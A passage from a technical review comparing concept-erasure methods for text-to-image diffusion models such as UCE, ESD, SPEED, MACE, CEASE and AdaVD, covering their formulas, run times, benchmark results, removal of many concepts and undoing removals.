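Double Projections, the closed-form method that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, also takes only a few seconds. It begins by calculating an anchor. The developer lists some harmless concepts, and the program finds the combination of their vectors that lies closest to the target's vector c. If the columns of a matrix S are the harmless vectors, the anchor is

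c* = S (SᵀS)⁺ Sᵀ c

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of inverse that exists even when some of the listed vectors duplicate each other. A close anchor keeps the edit small. The program then changes the weights by

ΔW = W_old (c* − c) xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖²

On an RTX 3090, UCE and Double Projections each took a few seconds to erase a concept, while ESD and AGE took minutes to hours. Like SPEED, Double Projections edits the model only in directions that no retained concept uses.

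Double Projections was fast and also gave better results than ESD and UCE on the ten Imagenette classes. It reduced average accuracy on the erased class to 0.8%, compared with 7.2% for ESD and 7.8% for UCE. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for ESD and 6.7 for UCE.

Churches were also much easier to erase than in the original ten-class test. ESD left them recognisable in 4% of pictures, compared with 54.2% before. UCE was now least effective on golf balls, which survived in 56% of pictures, although it had removed nearly all of them in the original test. Zhang and colleagues treated similar labels, such as "cassette player" and "tape player", as one class, but that should make erasure look worse, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement for churches. Which class seems hardest to erase evidently depends on the experimental setup as well as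 the object.

On Flux, Zhang and colleagues applied both closed-form methods, UCE and Double Projections, to the layers that first turn words into vectors. The target remained recognisable in an average of 23.9% of pictures after UCE and 1.0% after Double Projections. Their published timings are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the speed advantage of closed-form edits is probably larger on bigger models. Flux has more than ten times as many weights, which slows every pass of a fine-tuning method, while closed-form edits need no passes.

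### What Receler and AdvUnlearn do for their hour

Two of the slower methods spend their time searching for prompts that bring the concept back. Amara and colleagues measured both on the same A100:

| Method | Time per concept | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 seconds | 5.9 GB |
| ESD | 53 minutes | 9.4 GB |
| Receler | 59 minutes | 15.6 GB |
| AdvUnlearn | 66 minutes | 29.0 GB |

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, wanted to prevent failures such as a model that has lost "car" but still draws jeeps. They freeze the original weights and train only the added eraser layers. These learn ESD's goal, but a penalty discourages them from changing parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the target. To find the relevant parts, the program averages the attention shares of the target's words and marks every location above a threshold. The penalty is

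(1/L) Σ ‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

where o is the output of one eraser layer, L is the number of layers, and M is 1 at marked locations and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying location by location, so only changes outside the marked area count.

The program also trains a prompt to restore the erased concept. It adds a few adjustable vectors to the target's name and trains them until the edited model predicts the same noise that the original model predicted for the target. It then holds the vectors fixed while it trains the eraser layers to resist them, and keeps alternating between these two steps.

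Receler's eraser layers make up 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters, while the version of ESD that Gong and colleagues timed changed about 95% of them. Receler still takes slightly longer than ESD. Training fewer weights saves little time when every step has to run the whole network.

Amara and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn as running a similar search for prompts within ESD's training. It also trains on ordinary prompts to protect the quality of other pictures. It uses 29 GB of memory, more than the 24 GB on an RTX 3090 or 4090, so a developer with either card would have to change the settings or rent one with more memory.

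Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the expected attacker. Li and colleagues took 15,860 seconds (about four and a half hours) to erase nudity with AdvUnlearn and 4.5 seconds with the self-attacking version of SPEED. AdvUnlearn left less accidental nudity, but the only attack it resisted clearly better was UnlearnDiff, which needs the edited model's weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers would therefore gain less from using AdvUnlearn than one that publishes the weights.

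### Editing the prompt instead

*CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) removes the target from the encoded prompt without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 writes words related to the target and sentences containing those words. The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, 4,769 for sexual content and about 1,500 for a typical object. The program then finds the few directions that account for most of what these vectors have in common.

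When a user's prompt arrives, the program removes those directions from every vector in it. Pictures made from the stripped prompt lose some detail, so the program also adjusts the vectors during part of the denoising, using the original prompt as a guide. It blocks any adjustment along the removed directions to keep the target from returning. Without this block, detections of exposed body parts on I2P rose from 84 to 134.

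Tu and colleagues give the time for erasing one concept as 28 seconds on an RTX 4090. This figure is hard to compare with the time for a weight edit, because some of CE-SDWV's work recurs with every prompt. They set it beside results from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that uses a specially trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test the erasure of styles and objects. These are some of the figures:

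| Method | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-SDWV | 28 | 8.9 | 0.004 |
| UCE | 434 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 734 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| ESD | 6,163 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| SPM | 29,700 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

SPM took more than eight hours, but its add-on modules needed almost no storage. The storage figures for the other weight edits probably include many weights that the edits did not change. If UCE's 1.7 GB is a full copy of the model, the 2.2% of weights it changes would need only about 0.04 GB.

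### Why papers disagree about the same method

UCE takes 434 seconds in UnlearnCanvas, about 100 times the figure from Amara and colleagues and 360 times the one from Gong and colleagues. The table below lists the available times for erasing one concept, in seconds. The A100 column comes from Amara and colleagues, the RTX 3090 column from Gong and colleagues, and the nudity column from Li and colleagues, who don't name their processor.

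| Method | A100 | RTX 3090 | Nudity, processor not named | UnlearnCanvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 434 |
| RECE | – | 3.4 | 1.5 | – |
| Concept Ablation | – | 1,400 | – | 734 |
| ESD | 3,195 | 3,720 | – | 6,163 |
| Receler | 3,568 | – | 5,560 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 3,938 | – | 15,860 | – |

Hardware explains some of this, but it can't explain a hundredfold difference. The UnlearnCanvas time for UCE must include work that the other measurements leave out, or come from a different version of the program. Because UCE is so fast, smaller differences in what people time also affect its results. UCE took longer on the A100 than on the RTX 3090, although ESD ran faster on the A100. Three extra seconds of loading would account for the UCE result without noticeably changing ESD's.

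Settings affect erasure time more for the slow methods. Li and colleagues took 1.6 times as long as Amara and colleagues with Receler and 4.0 times as long with AdvUnlearn. A slower processor should have lengthened both by a similar factor. The rest of the gap probably comes from the number of training rounds or the effort spent on each attack, since one paper timed the erasure of nudity and the other averaged over its own list of concepts.

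Concept Ablation shows both problems. Gong and colleagues trained all of the U-Net's weights to remove nudity, not just the keys and values. Li and colleagues report 90 seconds per celebrity, which probably covers only the training, because also generating 1,000 training pictures in that time would require more than 11 pictures a second.

Despite these disagreements, every source that timed both kinds of method found closed-form edits faster than ESD or Concept Ablation. The size of the advantage is much less certain. UCE was about 3,100 times faster than ESD on the RTX 3090, but only 14 times faster in UnlearnCanvas.

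### From ten celebrities to a hundred

The gap widens when a developer has many concepts to remove. Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities and published these times in seconds. The last column shows the average time added by each name beyond the first ten.

| Method | 10 celebrities | 50 celebrities | 100 celebrities | Each extra name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 900 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 90 |
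| MACE | 207 | 936 | 1,736 | 17 |
| RECE | 2.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 0.09 |
| SPEED | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| UCE | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.007 |

UCE adds each new name to the sums in its formula, but the matrix it inverts stays the same size, so erasing 90 more celebrities adds only 0.6 seconds. RECE slows down more because it searches separately for what remains of each target after the edit. MACE has to train a module for every celebrity, so erasing 100 takes 29 minutes.

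Concept Ablation's times are exact multiples of 90 seconds, which suggests that Li and colleagues timed the erasure of one celebrity and multiplied by the number of celebrities. At that rate, erasing 100 names takes two and a half hours. With long lists, damage to the rest of the model matters as well as speed. UCE's edit took two seconds but did severe damage.

### What the published times leave out

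Timing usually starts after the developer has decided what to erase, what to protect and which settings to use. To choose fictional characters, Li and colleagues wrote a program that searched Wikipedia for characters whose pages had at least 500,000 views between 2020 and 2023. For their celebrity test, they used people whom Stable Diffusion draws well enough for a face detector to recognise, and identifying those people requires generating portraits and checking them.

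A developer can reuse such a list for later edits, but Zhang and colleagues recommend a short retain set of concepts closely related to the target, so a new target may need a new list.

Settings also change with the task. Gong and colleagues used three rounds of RECE for nudity but only one for artists' styles, where they also made λ a hundred times smaller. To choose the number of rounds for nudity, they ran five and generated a picture from the vector found before each round. The last two vectors no longer produced nudity, and erasing them would only have harmed other pictures. The time they report for RECE, about three seconds, does not include this experiment.

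Li and colleagues made SPEED's cut-off for free directions a thousand times stricter for long lists of celebrities than for a few characters. They also had to choose a setting for MACE, because its developers had published none for 50 celebrities. A developer can only discover a wrong setting by testing, and then has to repeat the edit, which takes seconds with UCE and most of an hour with ESD.

### Testing can take longer than editing

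A developer who repeats the usual tests after one edit has to generate almost 40,000 pictures. The times below assume two seconds per picture on one graphics processor.

| Test | Pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 500 pictures of each class | 5,000 | 2.8 hours |
| I2P | 4,703 | 2.6 hours |
| MS-COCO | 30,000 | 16.7 hours |
| Total | 39,703 | 22.1 hours |

The figure of two seconds per picture is an assumption, but ESD's running time gives a rough upper limit. Each ESD training step took 3.2 seconds on the A100 and included about half the denoising needed for a picture. A whole picture should therefore take no more than about six seconds on that GPU, and at that rate the tests would take almost three days. Generating pictures in batches is faster.

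At two seconds per picture, editing and testing take 22.1 hours with UCE and 22.9 hours with ESD. Although UCE edits 730 times as fast as ESD on the A100, it shortens the total by only about 4%. Tuning takes longer because the tests must be repeated for each setting. Tu and colleagues used I2P and 30,000 MS-COCO captions to compare five values for the number of directions that CE-SDWV removes. Generating the 173,515 pictures for that comparison would take four days on one processor at the same speed.

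A company with many processors can run the tests in parallel, because each test picture is independent of the others. A hundred processors could finish the 22 hours of tests in about 13 minutes. ESD's training steps must run in sequence, so its 53 minutes would then be the longest part of the process. A fast edit therefore saves the most time for developers who can also test quickly.

Li and colleagues test with 1,000 MS-COCO captions instead of 30,000, which would cut the total in this example to 5.9 hours. They also denoise in 20 steps. If the example uses 50 steps and time is proportional to the number of steps, the tests would take about 2.4 hours.

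However, FID becomes unreliable with so few pictures, because 1,000 are too few to estimate all the covariances of its 2,048 features well. After erasing nudity, Gong and colleagues compared the edited model's pictures with the original model's on 30,000 captions and got an FID of 1.82 for UCE and 2.82 for RECE. With 1,000 captions, Li and colleagues got 38.60 and 40.37. UCE scores better both times, but RECE's FID is 55% higher with 30,000 captions and only 5% higher with 1,000. Other settings differed too, but a short test could easily hide a real loss of quality.

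Small tests also miss rare failures. If an edited model still produces nudity in one picture out of 1,000, a test of 200 pictures has an 82% chance of containing none, while a test of 4,703 has less than a 1% chance. A service that generates a million pictures a day would produce about a thousand with nudity.

Damage to lookalikes takes less time to find, provided the test includes them. For each object, EraseBench covers the erased concept, three other names for it or kinds of it, and four lookalikes, with at least 100 pictures of each. That comes to about 800 pictures, or 27 minutes at two seconds each. A test of this kind revealed that erasing "cat" with Receler also damaged pictures of tigers, which could not have been found by testing thousands more pictures of houses.

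## What happens when many concepts are removed

A service that moderates its image generator will usually have to remove more than one concept. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a parent who asks a company to remove violent concepts and an artist who later wants their copyrighted work excluded. They also cite California's consumer privacy law, which lets people ask for the removal of their personal content. Earlier requests still apply when new ones arrive, so the list of concepts to remove grows.

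Each time a new concept must be removed, a developer can either return to the original model and remove the whole list in a single edit, or edit the already edited model and remove only the newest concept. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026), which is about deleting training pictures, sets out what each successive edit must do: carry out the new request, keep the model useful and leave earlier deletions working.

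### Up to 1,000 artists in one edit

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists. They erased some of the artists in a single edit, put the rest in the retain set, and generated pictures for 30,000 MS-COCO captions. The LPIPS column shows how much these pictures differ from the original model's.

| Artists erased | Artists retained | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
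| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

After 100 artists were removed, the images still matched their captions almost as well as before, although they had changed more than twice as much as after UCE's nudity edit (0.30 against 0.12). After 500, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, had fallen by a third. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. But each time they added an artist to the erasure list, they also took that artist out of the retain set, so the smaller retain set could explain the drop just as well.

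Images in the styles of artists on neither the erasure list nor the retain list got worse sooner. They hardly changed with up to 50 removals but began to degrade beyond 100. In another test, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten artists and varied the size of the retain set. The styles of artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged only when the retain set had 500 or more artists.

A real moderation list would also mix different kinds of concept. UCE handled such a mix well in a single edit that erased artists' styles, reduced gender bias in pictures of professions and suppressed nudity. The combined edit reduced nudity by 58%, compared with 49% for the edit that targeted only nudity, and corrected gender bias nearly as well as a separate edit.

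### A hundred celebrities in one edit

UCE did much worse when Li and colleagues tested it against their own method, SPEED. They erased 10, 50 or 100 celebrities, using "person" as the anchor and the same 100 other celebrities as the retain set each time. They then used a face recogniser to identify the people in 500 pictures of erased celebrities and 500 of retained ones. The CLIP scores are for 1,000 MS-COCO captions.

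| Method | Retained recognised after 10 removals | After 50 | After 100 | Erased recognised after 100 | CLIP score after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.66% | 89.66% | 89.66% | 90.18% | 26.53 |
| UCE | 71.19% | 31.94% | 20.92% | 0.00% | 13.49 |
| RECE | 67.43% | 19.77% | 23.71% | 2.43% | 12.09 |
| Concept Ablation | 77.89% | 75.44% | 58.82% | 42.86% | 14.93 |
| MACE | 87.73% | 84.31% | 80.20% | 4.80% | 24.80 |
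| SPEED | 89.09% | 88.48% | 85.54% | 5.87% | 26.22 |

UCE removed all 100 targets, but it also made most of the retained celebrities unrecognisable and halved the CLIP score. MACE and SPEED left about one in 20 erased celebrities recognisable but did far less damage. SPEED, which restricts the edit to directions that the retained concepts hardly use, preserved the most.

The retained celebrities in this test are the same people the methods were set up to protect. SPEED's 85.54% is therefore weak evidence of how it affects celebrities who were neither erased nor protected. Its CLIP score is more reassuring, because the captions describe everyday scenes, which the celebrity-only retain set did not cover.

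The damage depends on more than the number of concepts removed. When Li and colleagues used MACE to erase just three cartoon characters (Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob), its CLIP score fell to 23.39, lower than after erasing 100 celebrities. Its FID was also worse, at 66.39 compared with 50.41 for the celebrities. They used MACE's standard settings, which may suit celebrities better than cartoons.

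### Why the two tests disagree about UCE

After 100 removals, UCE had an FID of 15.09 in its own test, where Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues compared the edited model's pictures with real photographs. It had an FID of 185.46 in the celebrity test, where Li and colleagues compared the edited model's pictures with the original model's. These figures measure different things, because an edit can change a picture considerably without making it look less like a photograph. Li and colleagues also used 1,000 captions instead of 30,000, which inflates FID.

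Neither difference explains why CLIP scores fell by 4% in one test and 49% in the other. A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its own caption, and 1,000 captions are enough for a stable average.

The difference in retain sets probably explains much of the gap. UCE had 900 artists to preserve in one test and 100 celebrities in the other. A text vector has 768 dimensions, so 900 varied names could cover almost every direction in which an edit might do damage. A hundred names cover at most 100 directions, and only UCE's general safeguard protects the rest.

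But the retain set can't be the whole explanation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues also erased all ten Imagenette classes in one edit, without retaining anything, and the CLIP score fell by only 1%, from 31.32 to 31.02. Erasing ten celebrities lowered it by 9% even with 100 others retained, possibly because many MS-COCO captions describe people, so edits that disturb faces and the word "person" affect more of the test. The two teams may also have set UCE's strengths differently.

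### How MACE combines its modules

MACE is a three-step method designed for long lists of concepts. It can erase up to 100, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025).

1. **Cleaning the other words in the prompt.** The text encoder mixes each word's meaning into the words that follow. In "Tom Cruise in an official photo", the vector for "photo" therefore carries traces of Tom Cruise. A closed-form edit gives such words the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had named a generic person.
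2. **Training one module per concept.** Each module is a LoRA, a small correction to the weights made by multiplying two thin matrices, so it has few numbers to train. Training reduces the attention that the target's name receives in the part of the picture where the target appears.
3. **Merging the modules.** Simply adding up 100 corrections would let them disturb one another. MACE instead solves another least-squares problem. It looks for one set of weights that treats each target as its own module would, while changing the outputs for retained concepts as little as possible.

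MACE learns each removal in a separate module, which may be why it preserves more than UCE. But its last step is still a compromise between many requirements, and the retained celebrities are recognized less often as more celebrities are removed.

### Why errors add up

The earlier formula for UCE's effect on other words extends to a list of targets. The output for a word with vector q changes by

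ΔW q = Σ (v* − W_old c) · (cᵀ N⁻¹ q)

with one term for each target c. As before, v* is the output that should replace the target's, and N is the matrix that UCE inverts. The second bracket is a single number that measures how much q overlaps with the target.

Suppose an edit has 100 targets, and each contributes a change of length 0.01 to the output for "bicycle". The combined change has length √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 if the individual changes are all perpendicular, and 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 if they all point the same way. The matrix N also grows with the number of targets, which reduces the overlaps and limits the damage from a single edit.

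Removing many celebrities works badly because their names have similar vectors and the edit maps them all to "person". Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Concept Ablation, where edits that shared an anchor changed the weights in highly correlated ways even when their targets were different.

UCE's retain set helps less as the list of targets grows. With ten targets and 100 retained concepts, the objective has ten terms that favor changing a concept and 100 that favor preserving one. With 100 targets, there are equal numbers of each, so the least-squares solution damages the retained concepts more to improve erasure.

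Li and colleagues offer a proof that UCE's error on the retained concepts cannot reach zero. The two-dimensional example is an exception because its "Van Gogh" is perpendicular to "painting". Real names almost always overlap a little, so the conclusion probably holds in practice.

### One removal after another

Editing an already edited model creates a further problem, because UCE penalises changes to a retained concept relative to the current model, not the original. If "bus" has already drifted, the next edit preserves the drifted version. The anchor concept can drift too. If an edit distorts "person", later edits that erase celebrities by redirecting them to "person" will use the distorted version.

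Lee and colleagues used Concept Ablation to remove 12 styles or 12 objects from the UnlearnCanvas model in two ways. The first removed the concepts one at a time, each from the already edited model. The second went back to the original model at each request and removed all the concepts requested so far together. Both kept the targets out of the pictures, but one-at-a-time removal soon ruined other styles and objects, which joint removal preserved much better.

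They attribute the difference to drift, the total distance between the edited weights and the original ones. Drift grew steadily when they removed concepts one at a time but hardly changed when they removed the whole list at once. In a controlled comparison, both approaches took 2,100 steps to remove six concepts, and one-at-a-time removal still caused much more drift, so extra training wasn't the reason.

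However, starting over with each new request takes more steps overall. In that comparison, removing one concept from the original model took 300 steps, two took 400, three took 800, four took 700, five took 1,300 and six took 2,100. A developer who started over after each of six requests would therefore need 5,600 steps in total, compared with 2,100 for removing the concepts one at a time without starting over.

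Lee and colleagues reduced the damage from removing many concepts by limiting how far each edit could move the weights, or by training a separate model for each removal and merging the models. They also tried projection, which removes the part of each training step that would affect concepts similar to the target. Projection gave the best protection to other concepts of the same type, whether they were erasing styles or objects.

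The projection failed over a longer series of removals. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* tested several methods by removing 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to identify the person in each picture. FID measures how far the edited model's pictures are from the original model's.

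| Method | Erased recognised | Retained recognised | CLIP score, MS-COCO | FID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | – |
| ESD-x | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| Concept Ablation with projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.15 | 303.9 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

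Concepts removed early mostly stayed removed as more were erased, but in several cases only because the model could no longer draw anyone recognisably. After SPEED's 100 edits, a prompt for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of a generic person. In one run, RECE's calculation failed at the 61st removal because it had to invert a matrix that had no inverse. ESD-x left more of the erased celebrities recognisable than any other method tested, but the researchers gave it only 200 training steps per name instead of the usual 1,000.

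CEASE, the paper's own method, adds two rules to SPEED. Each edit must leave the output for "person", the shared anchor, exactly as it is. When the new target's output has already shifted noticeably, the edit must also avoid the directions in which earlier edits moved the outputs most. In this test, the first rule alone raised recognition of retained celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2% and cut FID from 107.2 to 48.6. Adding the second rule brought only a small further gain.

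With these rules, removing 100 celebrities one after another damaged everyday pictures about as little as SPEED did in a single edit. Li and colleagues got a CLIP score of 26.22 and an FID of 44.97 for that single edit, also on 1,000 captions. SPEED's poor result in the table may be partly due to its settings. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.1 for the directions an edit may use, while Li and colleagues used a much stricter 0.0001 for long lists of celebrities.

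CEASE's advantage also depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, CEASE left 34.2% of erased celebrities recognisable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED. SPEED also preserved slightly more of the retained celebrities, 72.0% against 69.6%, so it looks like the better choice for removing celebrities from that version.

Drift in the weights doesn't fully explain the damage. After the 100 edits, UCE had changed the value outputs for ordinary captions slightly less than CEASE had, but its pictures were far worse. That measurement left out the keys, which UCE also edits and CEASE does not. Li and colleagues had already found that editing the keys did more harm to other artists' styles.

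Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse when they used ESD to remove celebrities one after another from the larger model SDXL. They leave open how repeated removals affect transformer-based generators such as Flux.

A developer who uses a closed-form edit and has the original weights can avoid most of this by starting again from those weights whenever the list of concepts changes. This is easy with SPEED, which removes 100 names in seconds. The new model still needs testing, because removing a different set of concepts may damage different ones.

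### Undoing a removal

Sometimes a service needs to take a name off the list of removed concepts, perhaps because an artist has changed their mind or the removal has damaged something else. If the developer has kept the original weights, they can repeat the edit without that name. Keeping these weights takes little storage for a method such as UCE, which changes only a small part of the model.

After a series of closed-form edits, the weights equal the original weights plus the change made by each edit, so a developer who saved those changes can undo one by subtracting it. The result may not exactly match a model that never had that edit, because every later edit was calculated with the change in place. If two celebrities have similar vectors, subtracting the first one's edit could partly restore the model's ability to generate the second.

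With MACE, developers who have kept the separate modules have another way to restore a concept. They could merge the modules again without the one for that concept, although they would also need to redo MACE's first step, leaving out that concept.

The edited weights alone may not contain enough information to reverse an edit by calculation. In the two-dimensional example, "Van Gogh" and "painting" have the same output after the edit, so the old output for "Van Gogh" cannot be calculated from the new matrix. Further training can supply the missing information. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that concepts erased with UCE and ESD often returned in recognisable form after light fine-tuning.

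Partly reversing an erasure can have unpredictable effects. Lee and colleagues gradually blended edited weights back toward the original ones and checked whether the erased concept had returned. Recognition stayed near zero up to a certain point, then jumped to nearly 100%, and that point differed from one concept to another. A later edit that happens to move the weights slightly back toward their original values might therefore have no visible effect on an earlier removal, while a slightly larger shift could bring the concept back in full.

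## Methods that act while the image is being made

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add safeguards that run on each request. A filter first examines the prompt, then a steering method changes the denoising, a detector checks the unfinished image, and finally a classifier checks the finished one.

### Filtering the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. More complex filters examine the prompt after the text encoder has turned it into vectors. Latent Guard adds a trained layer on top of the encoder to detect forbidden concepts in those vectors. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the vectors back into a sentence, then analyses the request in that sentence.

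*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt filter Latent Guard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with I2P prompts chosen because they produced especially explicit or shocking pictures. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 61.5% to 37.0%, and the share with shocking content from 95.0% to 62.5%. Prompt filters miss so much partly because a prompt such as "A woman looking seductive" can produce nudity without mentioning it. The filter also lowered the CLIP score for 5,000 harmless captions from 31.73 to 29.38, which suggests it blocked some of them.

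A prompt filter runs once per request, so the delay it adds doesn't grow with the number of denoising steps. When it blocks a request, the service also avoids the computation needed to generate the image.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering at every step

Safe Latent Diffusion, an early inference-time method, changes the formula for classifier-free guidance. Besides the usual predictions with and without the prompt, the network makes a third prediction for a text s that lists the unwanted concepts. In its simplest form, the generator then uses

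ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − μ · (ε(z, s) − ε(z, ∅))]

where μ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and the generator used 0.95. If the prediction for the unwanted concepts is 0.26 and μ is 1, the generator now uses 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.50. ESD trains a model to make a similar subtraction, while Safe Latent Diffusion repeats it at every step of every picture.

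The developer only has to write the list, but a long list weakens the method. Meng and colleagues used the strongest setting to suppress six concepts at once. Nudity fell to 3.5%, but 64.0% of the pictures for bird prompts still showed a bird. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, suggest that the text encoder can't give each concept enough weight when all the names share one prompt. The encoder also cuts off text beyond a fixed length, so names at the end of a long list may have no effect.

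The third prediction should make denoising about 50% slower. On an A100, Meng and colleagues measured 2.81 seconds per picture without the method and 3.95 seconds with it, an increase of 41%. The increase is smaller than 50% probably because some of the work, such as decoding the final picture, stays the same.

Negative prompting avoids the third prediction by replacing the empty prompt with the unwanted concept. It needs no more computation than ordinary guidance, but it pushes every image away from the concept, even images unrelated to it.

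### AdaVD: removing the target from the values

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that changes only the words related to the target. Their method, AdaVD, works on the values in cross-attention. For a word with value vector v and a target with value vector t, it calculates

v_new = v − δ · (tᵀv / tᵀt) · t

At δ = 1, this removes exactly the part of v that lies along t. The factor δ depends on how similar the two vectors are:

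δ = 2 / (1 + e^(−100 · (cos(t, v) − 0.93)))

The cosine, cos(t, v), is 1 when the vectors t and v point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The factor switches from almost 0 to almost 2 around a cosine of 0.93.

In the two-dimensional example, "Van Gogh" is (1, 0) and "Monet" is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. This makes δ about 0.000005 for "Monet", whose vector barely changes. For "Van Gogh" itself, δ is about 2, so AdaVD reverses the vector to (−1, 0) instead of just removing it.

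This selectivity shows in the results for erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Snoopy: CLIP score | Mickey Mouse: FID | Dog: FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.51 | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27.84 | 48.12 | 41.95 |
| Negative prompting | 23.66 | 59.58 | 67.51 |
| Concept Ablation | 25.38 | 38.44 | 27.76 |
| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 43.27 |
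| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 2.32 |

AdaVD erased Snoopy slightly better than MACE and changed the other pictures far less. Safe Latent Diffusion damaged pictures of dogs almost as much as MACE did but barely affected those of Snoopy.

The narrow threshold can also let through words that evoke the target without closely resembling its name. AdaVD failed to remove Van Gogh's style when the prompt also mentioned *The Starry Night*. Wang and colleagues corrected this by doubling the maximum of δ or adding "Starry Night" as a target.

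To erase several targets at once, AdaVD removes the space that their value vectors span. Wang and colleagues show examples with up to 40 targets, where small changes to other pictures began to add up. Preparing ten targets took four seconds on an A40, another data-centre processor. Each picture then took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.4 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 0.9 for a model whose weights had been edited by Concept Ablation or MACE.

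Some of AdaVD's extra 0.9 seconds may be avoidable. Values depend only on the prompt, so a program could calculate the new values once per picture and reuse them at every denoising step.

### Finding the poodle in "mammal"

A method that looks for words similar to the target can miss a poodle when the target is "mammal". Semantic Surgery, for example, subtracts the target from the encoded prompt before denoising begins:

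c_new = c − β · Σ w · (E(k) − E(∅))

Here E(k) is the encoding of a word k that the method has matched to the target, E(∅) is the encoding of an empty prompt, w is the word's share of the correction, and β sets the overall strength. If the method doesn't match "poodle" to "mammal", it subtracts nothing.

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) adds a search of WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. The search identifies a poodle as a mammal. A separate rule checks compound nouns as a whole, so the word "bat" doesn't make a baseball bat count as a mammal.

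The HGSS method also tries to stop an erased object's attributes from moving to other objects. At three of the 50 denoising steps, it adjusts the encoded prompt so that each remaining adjective acts on the same part of the picture as its noun.

On the SEE benchmark of side effects, subclass survival was 10.02% with HGSS, 29.54% with Semantic Surgery, between 81% and 84% with each of six weight edits, and 91.65% with the unedited model. Attributes appeared on a surviving object in 38.30% of cases with HGSS, 82.22% with Semantic Surgery, and 35.01% with the unedited model, so HGSS removed most of the extra leakage that Semantic Surgery had caused.

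But HGSS may succeed partly by removing too much. Related concepts that should have survived scored only 30.04%, about the same as the 31.22% for Semantic Surgery. The unedited model scored 92.17%, and the weight edits scored between 53% and 67%. Dai and colleagues warn that they chose the concepts to preserve differently for the two inference-time methods, so this isn't a fair comparison with the weight edits. Even so, 30% is too low to support a claim that HGSS preserves related concepts.

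On UnlearnCanvas, HGSS preserved far more, scoring 94.63% for retaining other objects, though Semantic Surgery scored 98.27%. HGSS needs only the name of a new target, with no training or preparation. It took about 1.3 times as long per image as Semantic Surgery on an L40S GPU, apparently mostly because each of its three adjustments requires backpropagation through the U-Net.

### Methods that end up in the weights

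Two other methods from 2026 start from ideas used during generation but produce an edited model. In July, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduced PARSE, which extends AdaVD's approach from one direction to many. PARSE needs no gradient training of the generator's weights, but it needs considerable preparation.

PARSE first searches the text encoder's whole vocabulary for words that steer denoising in much the same way as the target. It compares the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions for each word, then checks stored pictures to discard words that don't really show the target. From the remaining words it builds a set of perpendicular directions E and multiplies every value vector by

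P = I − EEᵀ

which removes those directions. Before doing so, it takes out of E whatever overlaps with the concepts to be kept. It then searches for new text vectors that bring the target back and adds them to E if they differ enough from the directions already there.

Other concepts can't be fully protected, because the retain set contains about 40,000 words on average, far more than the 768 dimensions of a text vector.

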